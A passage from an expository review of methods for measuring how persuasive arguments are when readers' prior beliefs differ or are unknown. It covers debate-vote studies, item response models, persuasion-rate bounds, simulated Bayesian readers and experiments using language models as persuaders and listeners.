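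A program that sees only the text of a debate has to predict the same winner for every voter. Because voters often disagreed, no such program could have predicted more than 75.4% of the votes on politics debates correctly. The same limit applies to a strength score that ignores the reader. A program given only which debater shared the voter's politics predicted 80.4% correctly.

Some of this probably reflects loyalty, since voters could see the debaters' profiles and a liberal could reward a fellow liberal without being impressed by the argument. The language features were also crude, mostly counts of things like questions, links and swear words. Features that captured the arguments better would have narrowed the gap, but they could not have closed it on politics debates.

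*Differential Memory for Belief-Congruent versus Belief-Incongruent Arguments Cannot Explain Belief-Driven Argument Evaluation* reports an experiment with 112 Americans in which voters' loyalty could play no such role, because the arguments appeared without their authors' names or politics. Prior belief still affected the ratings. A difference of 3.4 steps on the seven-point belief scale changed them as much as the difference between a good argument and an inconsistent one. The study's statistical model therefore predicts that raters who are more than 3.4 steps higher on the belief scale than a second group will rate an inconsistent argument above the second group's rating of a good one. A developer who has different people rate two language models' texts could rank the models in the wrong order solely because the raters' prior beliefs differ.

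The researchers also tested one explanation of why belief affects ratings. An argument that people agree with might remind them of other facts on the same side, which they then credit to the argument. If so, they should later "recognise" supporting statements whether or not the argument contained them. Participants took a surprise memory test with ten statements for each argument. The effect of prior beliefs on memory varied between arguments, and the researchers suggest that people use their beliefs as a memory aid only when the task is hard. The cause of the effect on ratings is still unknown.

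### Do different groups respond alike?

A defender of strength scores can reply that prior beliefs often change the level of people's responses without changing which argument does better. Several earlier results fit this reply. In the experiment just described, the gap between good and inconsistent arguments did not detectably depend on belief (p = .553), and left-leaning and right-leaning raters ranked the PERSUASIO debaters similarly. Tailoring conversations to each participant should make them much more persuasive if people need different arguments, but it added very little.

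*Argument Strength is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Lukin, Anand and colleagues, 2017) reports a similar result for belief change. Participants gave their position on an issue such as the death penalty, read a short text and answered again. The text was either a balanced summary by experts or a factual or emotional exchange from an online forum. The researchers called people entrenched if their first answer was close to either end of the scale, and neutral otherwise. Across 5,185 responses, neutral people moved by 0.51 on average and entrenched people by 0.43.

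| Text | Neutral readers | Entrenched readers |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced summary | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Factual exchange | 0.39 | 0.27 |
| Emotional exchange | 0.37 | 0.35 |

The advantage of one kind of text over another did not clearly depend on whether readers were neutral or entrenched (the interaction was not significant). The balanced summaries moved both groups most, so a developer could have chosen them without knowing anyone's prior belief.

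The factual exchanges moved neutral readers 0.12 more than entrenched ones, and the emotional exchanges moved them 0.02 more. The gap between those two differences is 0.10, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.09 to 0.29 if each response is treated as independent. The top of that range is larger than the effect of a factual exchange on entrenched readers, so the result doesn't show that the interaction is zero. The factual exchanges did slightly better than the emotional ones among neutral readers and slightly worse among entrenched ones. This is probably noise, but developers can't determine from this study which of the two to use for either group.

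A balanced summary argues for neither side, so these figures measure how far answers moved, not whether people moved toward a particular conclusion. Participants answered on a finely graded slider, and there was no control group to show how far their answers would have drifted if they had read nothing. Readers' personalities mattered as well as their prior beliefs. When Lukin and colleagues predicted whether a person's belief would change a lot, and in which direction, adding personality scores raised the F1 from 0.44 to 0.56 for emotional exchanges, but only from 0.51 to 0.52 for balanced summaries.

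Kornilova, Argyle and Eidelman (2022), in *An Item Response Theory Framework for Persuasion*, provide a formula that makes the defender's assumption explicit. They borrow it from exam testing, where it separates a student's ability from a question's difficulty. The probability that reader *i* responds to text *j* is

σ(αᵢ × φⱼ − βⱼ)

where σ (sigma) is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability. Here α describes the reader, β is how hard the text is to accept for everyone, and φ (phi) is how far the text's appeal depends on the reader. If φ is the same positive number for every text, all readers rank the texts in the same order, as the defender hopes. If φ varies, the order can depend on who is reading.

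Suppose a broad text has φ = 0 and β = −0.5, which gives it a 0.62 chance of persuading any reader. A partisan text with φ = 2 and β = 0 has a 0.88 chance with readers whose α is 1 and a 0.12 chance with readers whose α is −1. If the audience is split evenly between these two groups, the partisan text succeeds 50% of the time, less often than the broad text. If 80% of the audience has an α of 1, the same partisan text succeeds 73% of the time, more often than the broad text.

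Kornilova and colleagues fitted this version to votes on debate.org and to about two million records of how people responded to campaign emails. For a smaller set of *New York Times* editorials, they used a simpler version in which a text's appeal doesn't depend on the reader's position. The simpler version was 75.4% accurate at predicting whether an editorial affected a reader, compared with 66.2% for a baseline that used only the audience. This result supports the defender less than it appears to, because the researchers counted an editorial as having an effect whether it challenged or reinforced the reader's view, so two readers who moved in opposite directions would both count as affected.

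Some results also suggest that groups respond differently. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) compared debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides, with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer. People judged factual claims about COVID-19 more accurately after debate than after consultancy, by 15.17% among those with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and by 4.73% among sceptics. But the difference between the groups after consultancy, which partly explains this contrast, was not statistically significant (p = 0.11), so the evidence is only suggestive. The study also measured accuracy rather than persuasion, and accuracy can improve when an argument fails to persuade.

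If effects are parallel across groups, strength scores are still useful for one important task, choosing between drafts for the same claim. A developer could test a score on whatever readers were available and expect the winning draft to win with other readers too. Parallel effects would not justify comparing models tested on different people or different topics, and the score still would not predict how far an audience will move.

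Parallel effects would also be a problem for the Bayesian account. Suppose an argument raises everyone's belief by six percentage points. Equal gains in points are unequal changes in odds, so a reader who started at 0.50 and one who started at 0.90 must have given the evidence different weight. With the same weight, the second reader would have gained only about two points. Results on agreement scales are harder to interpret this way, because a rating of 90 out of 100 for agreement with a policy isn't a probability of 0.9.

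Group averages can also hide reversals. Researchers usually divide people by party or by how extreme their first answer was, but Clara and Dev gave the same first answer and might well vote for the same party. In the Stick Contest, the researchers could tell the people whose beliefs fell from those whose beliefs stayed put only because they had asked each person what they expected a contestant to do. A study of the leaflet would likewise have to ask readers what they believe about drivers.

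## What can be measured when prior beliefs are unknown

A developer who publishes a leaflet online can't ask its readers beforehand what they believe about drivers, or even about cycle lanes. The developer can still work out the largest and smallest effect the leaflet could have, estimate the share of people it persuades, or use a model in place of the readers. Each method replaces the missing answers with an assumption, and some of these assumptions are much easier to check than others.

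### The range of possible gains

Suppose every reader gives the leaflet's evidence the same likelihood ratio, L, and L is above 1. A reader with prior odds of o then has posterior odds of Lo. Since odds of o correspond to a probability of o ÷ (1 + o), the reader's belief rises by

gain = Lo ÷ (1 + Lo) − o ÷ (1 + o)

Putting the two fractions over a common denominator, and then dividing top and bottom by o, gives

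gain = (L − 1) ÷ (L + 1 + Lo + 1/o)

Only the terms Lo and 1/o depend on the reader. Their product is always L, and two positive numbers with a fixed product have the smallest sum when they are equal. The gain is therefore largest when Lo = 1/o, which means prior odds of 1/√L. Both terms then equal √L, and

largest gain = (L − 1) ÷ (L + 1 + 2√L) = (√L − 1) ÷ (√L + 1)

The last step works because L − 1 equals (√L − 1)(√L + 1) and the denominator is (√L + 1)². The gain shrinks to 0 as the reader approaches certainty in either direction. A developer who knows nothing about the audience can therefore say that the gain lies between 0 and one-third for an L of 4, and between 0 and one-half for an L of 9.

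Although these two ranges overlap, the text with the higher ratio raises every reader's belief further, but the developer can't say by how much.

A little knowledge of the audience can narrow the range a lot. If every reader starts between 0.4 and 0.6, an L of 4 produces a gain of between 26 and 33 points. Knowing only the average prior belief helps much less, because people can be far apart, as in the divided town. If half the residents are certain that injuries will fall and half are certain that they won't, the average is 0.5 but the leaflet changes nobody's belief. A developer who can run one short survey should therefore look at how spread out the answers are.

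The formula also gives a lower bound on a text's likelihood ratio. If the text raises average belief by g, its ratio must be at least ((1 + g) ÷ (1 − g))². In the divided town, the leaflet with a ratio of 4 raised average belief by 14 points. Someone who knew only that increase could conclude that the ratio was at least 1.76, which is correct but not very informative.

All of this fails if readers disagree about the likelihood ratio, L. Ana gave the report from the neighbouring town a ratio of 3, and her neighbour gave it 1.2, so the largest possible gains are 27 points for readers who share her ratio and 5 for readers who share his. The problem is worse when readers disagree about which way the evidence points. The news that cycling would double had a ratio of 7/3 for Clara and 3/7 for Dev. If a developer knows only that readers' ratios lie somewhere between those two, the change in belief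 could be anything from a fall of 21 points to a rise of 21. Readers who under-react to evidence are less of a problem, since their gains still fall inside the range.

### The persuasion rate

Economists who study the effects of news and campaigns often measure only whether people agree or act, not how strongly they believe. Jun and Lee (2018), in *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion*, define the *persuasion rate* as the share of people who agree after receiving a message, among those who would not have agreed without it. People who would have agreed anyway are excluded because the message can't have persuaded them to agree.

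Suppose researchers choose at random who reads the cycle-lane leaflet, and everyone chosen reads it. Afterwards, 60% of the readers agree that injuries will fall, compared with 50% of the control group. The table shows two ways 100 residents could produce these figures.

| Residents who | Nobody put off | As many put off as possible |
|---|---|---|
| agree with or without the leaflet | 50 | 10 |
| agree only if they read it (persuaded) | 10 | 50 |
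| agree only if they don't read it (put off) | 0 | 40 |
| agree in neither case | 40 | 0 |
| **Persuasion rate** | 10 of 50, or 20% | 50 of 50, or 100% |

The experiment can't distinguish these cases, or any case in between, because nobody both reads the leaflet and doesn't read it. Jun and Lee assume that nobody is put off, which reduces the rate to

(0.60 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.20

Without that assumption, the same data allow any rate from 20% to 100%.

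Unlike a simple difference, the persuasion rate accounts for how many people were left to persuade. Jun and Lee recalculated the results of several studies of voter turnout. In one, turnout was 70% with the treatment and 69% without it. In another, about television, 45.5% of people stayed at home with the treatment and 43.5% without it. The second effect is twice as large in percentage points, but the lower limits on the two persuasion rates are almost the same, at 3.2% and 3.5%. This is because a much smaller share of people in the first study were left to persuade.

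However, a yes-or-no answer hides most changes of belief. If people say they agree whenever their belief is above 0.5, a resident who goes from 0.1 to 0.45 counts as unpersuaded, while one who goes from 0.49 to 0.51 counts as persuaded. The rate therefore still depends on prior beliefs, particularly on how many people start just below 0.5.

It is reasonable to assume that some messages, such as a reminder to vote, put nobody off. The assumption is less safe for arguments, since Dev's belief fell after he read a true statement, and in the Stick Contest weak evidence lowered belief. *Bounding the Effect of Persuasion with Monotonicity Assumptions* (2025) mentions a 2024 method by Ji and colleagues that drops the assumption and instead uses facts about the participants to narrow the range.

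The cycle-lane example shows why such facts help. Suppose the researchers had asked residents about drivers beforehand. Half think like Clara, and 90% of them agree after reading the leaflet. The other half think like Dev, and 30% of them agree after reading it. In both halves, 50% of the control group agree, so overall agreement is still 60% with the leaflet and 50% without it. Among people like Clara, at most 10 in 100 can have been put off, so the persuasion rate is between 80% and 100%. Among people like Dev, at least 20 in 100 were put off, so the rate is between 0% and 60%. The overall rate must therefore be between 40% and 80%. This range is half as wide as the one without the extra question, and it starts above 20%, so the estimate that assumed nobody was put off was too low.

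Many people who receive a leaflet never read it, which makes the persuasion rate harder to estimate. Jun and Lee illustrate this with an experiment that gave randomly chosen people a free subscription to *The Washington Post*. In a follow-up survey, 34.6% of them reported voting for the Democratic candidate for governor, compared with 29.6% of those without the subscription. Even assuming that reading a newspaper put nobody off voting Democratic, the persuasion rate of reading one regularly could have been anywhere from 7% to 63%. If the survey hadn't recorded who read a newspaper, the upper limit would have been 100%.

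The estimated rate was 81% among people who became regular readers because of the subscription. They were only about 6% of the sample, however, and the 80% confidence interval ran from 12% to 100%. An older formula, used in many studies, gives a rate of 110% for these data, which is impossible for a share.

These ranges have a different meaning from the interval in Pfeifer's *s*. The leaflet has a true persuasion rate, and better data about residents would bring the limits closer to it. The interval from 0.72 to 0.82 in Pfeifer's score reflects what the two premises leave open, so adding a premise about what happens without a lane would narrow it, but surveying more residents would not. Pfeifer's penalty for width is a judgement about the argument, and applying it to a persuasion rate would lower the leaflet's score because of how somebody designed the survey.

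### Modelling the audience

A developer who has some idea who the readers are can replace the single unknown prior with a distribution of prior beliefs. The *beta distribution* is a convenient choice because it covers the range from 0 to 1 and needs only two numbers, *a* and *b*. Its average is *a* ÷ (*a* + *b*), and for a given average, larger values of *a* and *b* mean that beliefs cluster more closely around it. The computer scientists Emmanuel Hadoux and Anthony Hunter have used beta distributions to represent the beliefs of different groups within an audience.

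The table gives the average gain from evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 in three audiences whose average prior belief is 0.5.

| Audience | a and b | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Most people close to 0.5 | 10 and 10 | 29 points |
| Every belief equally common | 1 and 1 | 22 points |
| Many people close to 0 or 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 17 points |

A single expected gain is more useful than a range from 0 to 33 points, but a developer who guessed *a* and *b* has largely guessed that gain. The beta distribution is also an assumption, and it can't represent a town where prior beliefs cluster around both 0.2 and 0.7.

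When a user's beliefs are unknown, other people's answers are a better guide to them than guesswork. *Strategic Argumentation Dialogues for Persuasion* (Hadoux, Hunter and Polberg, 2021) describes a system that argues with users whose beliefs are unknown. In its example, a student won't join a programme to stop smoking and doesn't say why. She may think that quitting will make her lose too much weight or gain too much, and an answer to one worry is useless against the other.

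The researchers asked crowd workers which arguments they believe and what concerns them, and used the answers to build a model of the user. During a conversation, the program simulates how the user might respond to different arguments and uses the results to choose its next move. In a study with human participants, it was more persuasive than a baseline program that ignored beliefs and concerns. The study tested the whole program, so the model of beliefs could be poor and the attention to concerns could explain the result.

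*Item response models* infer what a reader is like from how the reader reacted to earlier texts. The simplest, the Rasch model, is the earlier formula for reader *i* and text *j* without φ, the term that let a text's appeal depend on who was reading:

σ(αᵢ − βⱼ)

Here α is how easily the reader responds, and β is still the text's difficulty. Suppose three texts have β values of −1, 0 and 1, and a reader responds to the first two but not the third. If her α is 1, the probability of these responses is 0.88 × 0.73 × 0.50, or 0.32. If it is −1, the probability is 0.50 × 0.27 × 0.88, or 0.12. The responses are 2.7 times as probable if her α is 1. This likelihood ratio is about the reader, not the claim, and because it is small, the method needs many reactions from each person.

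Kornilova and colleagues included only debate voters who had voted at least ten times and email recipients with at least 15 emails. In the debates, the α values that the model inferred from votes clearly separated liberals from conservatives, although the model was not given the voters' politics. Its best accuracy in predicting debate votes was 62.6%, compared with 50% for guessing. For the emails, which asked people to take actions such as contacting a legislator, the best accuracy was 78.1%, compared with 71.0% for a baseline that used only how often each person had acted before.

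These predictions concern real people's reactions, which most of the methods in this section do not address. But α is a general tendency to respond, or a political leaning, not a prior belief in any particular claim. Kornilova and colleagues also tested the models on new texts with readers whose past reactions were on record, whereas a developer with an unknown audience has no such record for any reader.

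### Simulating a reader's changing beliefs

*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) describes PersuasionTrace, which includes a platform for experiments on people and a simulated reader. On the platform, people talk with GPT-5 about a claim and report their belief at the start and after every message. In one group of 84 conversations, about half the people barely changed their belief. The rest changed theirs a lot early in the conversation, then partly reverted.

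The simulated reader holds its beliefs in a *Bayesian network*, a diagram that specifies how the probability of each belief depends on others. For each of 27 claims, one language model proposed four related beliefs and the links between them. For the claim that social media are making people stupid, a related belief might be that short videos reduce attention spans. A second language model supplied the probabilities. The simulator then handles each message in three steps:

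1. A language model splits the message into separate claims. It scores how strongly each one supports the persuader's side, how relevant it is to each belief, and how far it relies on logic, emotion or authority.
2. The simulator converts these scores into likelihood ratios and updates the network.
3. A language model writes a reply that fits the new beliefs.

In the second step, the likelihood ratio of a supporting claim is 1 + f × u, where *f* combines the claim's relevance with how well its style suits the reader, and *u* is the support score rescaled so that neutral is 0 and full support is 1. If *f* is 0.5 and *u* is 0.8, the ratio is 1.4, which raises a belief of 0.50 to 0.58. The update is Bayesian in form, but it converts strength ratings into belief change by a rule the researchers chose, not by estimating how probable the message would be if the claim were true and if it were false.

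The simulator also relies on assumed starting beliefs. Moore and colleagues ran equal numbers of conversations from each of five bands of starting belief, so two in every five simulated readers began below 0.35. Only eight of the 84 people who discussed social media began below that level.

To compare the simulator with people, the researchers used the same 84 conversations, in which participants had also reported their related beliefs. They started the simulator from each person's own beliefs and compared its final beliefs with those of other people who had started in the same bands. The simulator's average error was 0.143, compared with 0.145 for two ordinary language models playing the reader and 0.151 for using one real person to predict another. The researchers call this a pilot because it covers one claim and the gaps are tiny.

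A simulator can't resemble people more closely than they resemble themselves, so an error below the human figure of 0.151 must partly reflect something other than realism. Probably, a simulator that gives typical answers is closer to most people than one randomly chosen person is. The error is also calculated from final beliefs and the total change in related ones, so it doesn't show whether the simulator's beliefs shift early and then move partly back, as people's do.

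Another test did take the whole path into account. GPT-5.4 read the conversations along with the belief reports and scored how human the reader seemed, from 0 to 100. The simulator averaged 81 and real people averaged 80, while the two ordinary language models scored between 64 and 65. But these scores are a language model's estimate of what human belief change looks like, and no person made the comparison.

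The ranking of persuaders depends heavily on the simulated reader. Moore and colleagues tested five recent language models and a program that only repeated "This proposition is true" or "This proposition is false", followed by the claim. The program ranked last of the six with the Bayesian reader, second with one ordinary language model as the reader and first with the other. It is hard to believe that bare repetition would persuade people better than every advanced model, so this result counts against using the two ordinary models as readers. But all the human participants talked with GPT-5, so the study has no human ranking to check the Bayesian reader's ranking against.

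### Language models as listeners

If a language model is the listener, its prior belief is no longer hidden. A developer can read off the probability that the model gives each answer before and after it sees a text. Nguyen, Du and colleagues (2025), in *How Persuasive is Your Context?*, use these probabilities to calculate a *targeted persuasion score*:

score = distance from the target before the text − distance from the target after it

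The target is the probability that the persuader wants each answer to have, usually 1 for a single answer and 0 for the rest. The distance is the Wasserstein distance, the least work needed to turn one set of probabilities into another. Moving probability between two answers takes more work if they are further apart. Suppose the question is how good a film is from 0 to 9, the target is 9, and the work per unit of probability moved is the gap between the two ratings divided by 9. If a review raises the model's average rating from 5.4 to 7.2, the distance falls from 0.4 to 0.2, so the score is 0.2.

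In the simplest version, every wrong answer is equally far from the target, and the score is the rise in the target's probability. If the question is whether injuries will fall, this score is the difference measure of confirmation, calculated from the model's probabilities instead of a person's.

Two other scores ignore the direction of the change. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) measures how far a text changes a model's answers overall, with 0 meaning no change. Roy's master's thesis, *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (2025), uses the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, which compares each set of probabilities with the average of the two. The divergence is 0.073 bits whether a leaflet moves a model from 0.5 to 0.8 or from 0.5 to 0.2. The targeted score is +0.3 in the first case and −0.3 in the second, so only the targeted score distinguishes persuading the model from dissuading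 it.

Nguyen and colleagues show that their score can detect effects missing from a model's most likely answer. They gave ten film reviews, nine positive and one negative, to Qwen2.5 models of four sizes and varied the position of the negative review. It had more influence at the beginning or end than in the middle, but this didn't show in the models' most likely ratings. The score needs a fixed list of possible answers, and the researchers looked only at the first token of each. They designed the score to measure how text influences a language model, and don't offer it as an estimate of how people would respond.

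Roy used language models with invented personal histories in place of people, as both persuader and sceptic, and measured the sceptic's beliefs before and after. In the thesis, Roy acknowledges that human sceptics would be ideal and cites time and resources as the reason for not using them. Roy presumes that models are reasonable substitutes because they learned from text that people wrote. The model's prior belief is therefore known, but it is an assumption that any group of people shares it.

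### Bayesian persuasion

A branch of economics called *Bayesian persuasion* starts from a prior belief that everyone knows. Suppose the council gives a probability of 0.3 that a lane would reduce injuries, and will build one only if that rises to at least 0.5. The campaign can commission a study, and the council knows how the study works. The campaign does best with a study that always reports success if the lane would reduce injuries, and reports success with a probability of 3/7 if it wouldn't. The probability that the study reports success is then 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7, or 0.6. If it does, the council raises its probability that the lane would reduce injuries to 0.3 ÷ 0.6, or 0.5, and builds the lane.

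The campaign therefore gets its lane 60% of the time. It would get the lane only 30% of the time with a perfectly accurate study, and never without a study. The council's belief doesn't rise on average, because it rises to 0.5 with probability 0.6 and falls to 0 with probability 0.4, which averages to the initial 0.3. Persuasion here means changing what the council does, so an experiment that measured only average belief change would miss it.

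The plan depends on the council's prior belief. If the council actually started at 0.2, the same favourable report would raise its belief only to 0.37, and the council would never build the lane.

In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) turned this theory into test environments in which one language model argues for a claim and another gives its position on a seven-point scale from strong opposition to strong support. The claims come from four collections, including Anthropic's experiment and ChangeMyView. The table shows the average gain on the scale from one round of persuasion, for a large reasoning model and a much smaller model that had no special training in persuasion.

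| Listener | DeepSeek-R1 persuading | Llama-3.2-3B persuading |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.23 | −0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.48 | 1.21 |

With each listener, replacing the small persuader with the large one added between 0.10 and 0.27 points. With either persuader, replacing Llama with Mistral as the listener added more than 1.2 points. The small model also did better with Mistral than the large model did with Llama or Qwen. The gain in these environments therefore depends at least as much on the listener as on the persuader. DeepSeek-R1 was more persuasive than the small model with all three listeners, so the order of persuaders may be safer to use than the size of the gains. However, Moore and colleagues found that even the order can change.

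The theory requires a known prior, but Cheng and You had to estimate each listener's prior, using the probabilities the listener gave to words as a proxy for its confidence in the claim. They report that gains were generally larger when confidence was medium to high, and consider this consistent with the theory's prediction that persuasion works best on listeners with intermediate beliefs. The result fits that prediction only partly, because listeners who are already very confident should have little room to become more confident.

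Cheng and You also asked 45 people to judge transcripts of these conversations. They rated most of the listener's changes of position as reasonable in direction and size. This is evidence that the changes look plausible, but nobody measured whether the arguments changed the judges' own beliefs. Anthropic's before-and-after ratings would allow a stricter check. Researchers could give a model listener a participant's first rating, show it the argument the participant read, and see whether its rating changes as much as the participant's did.
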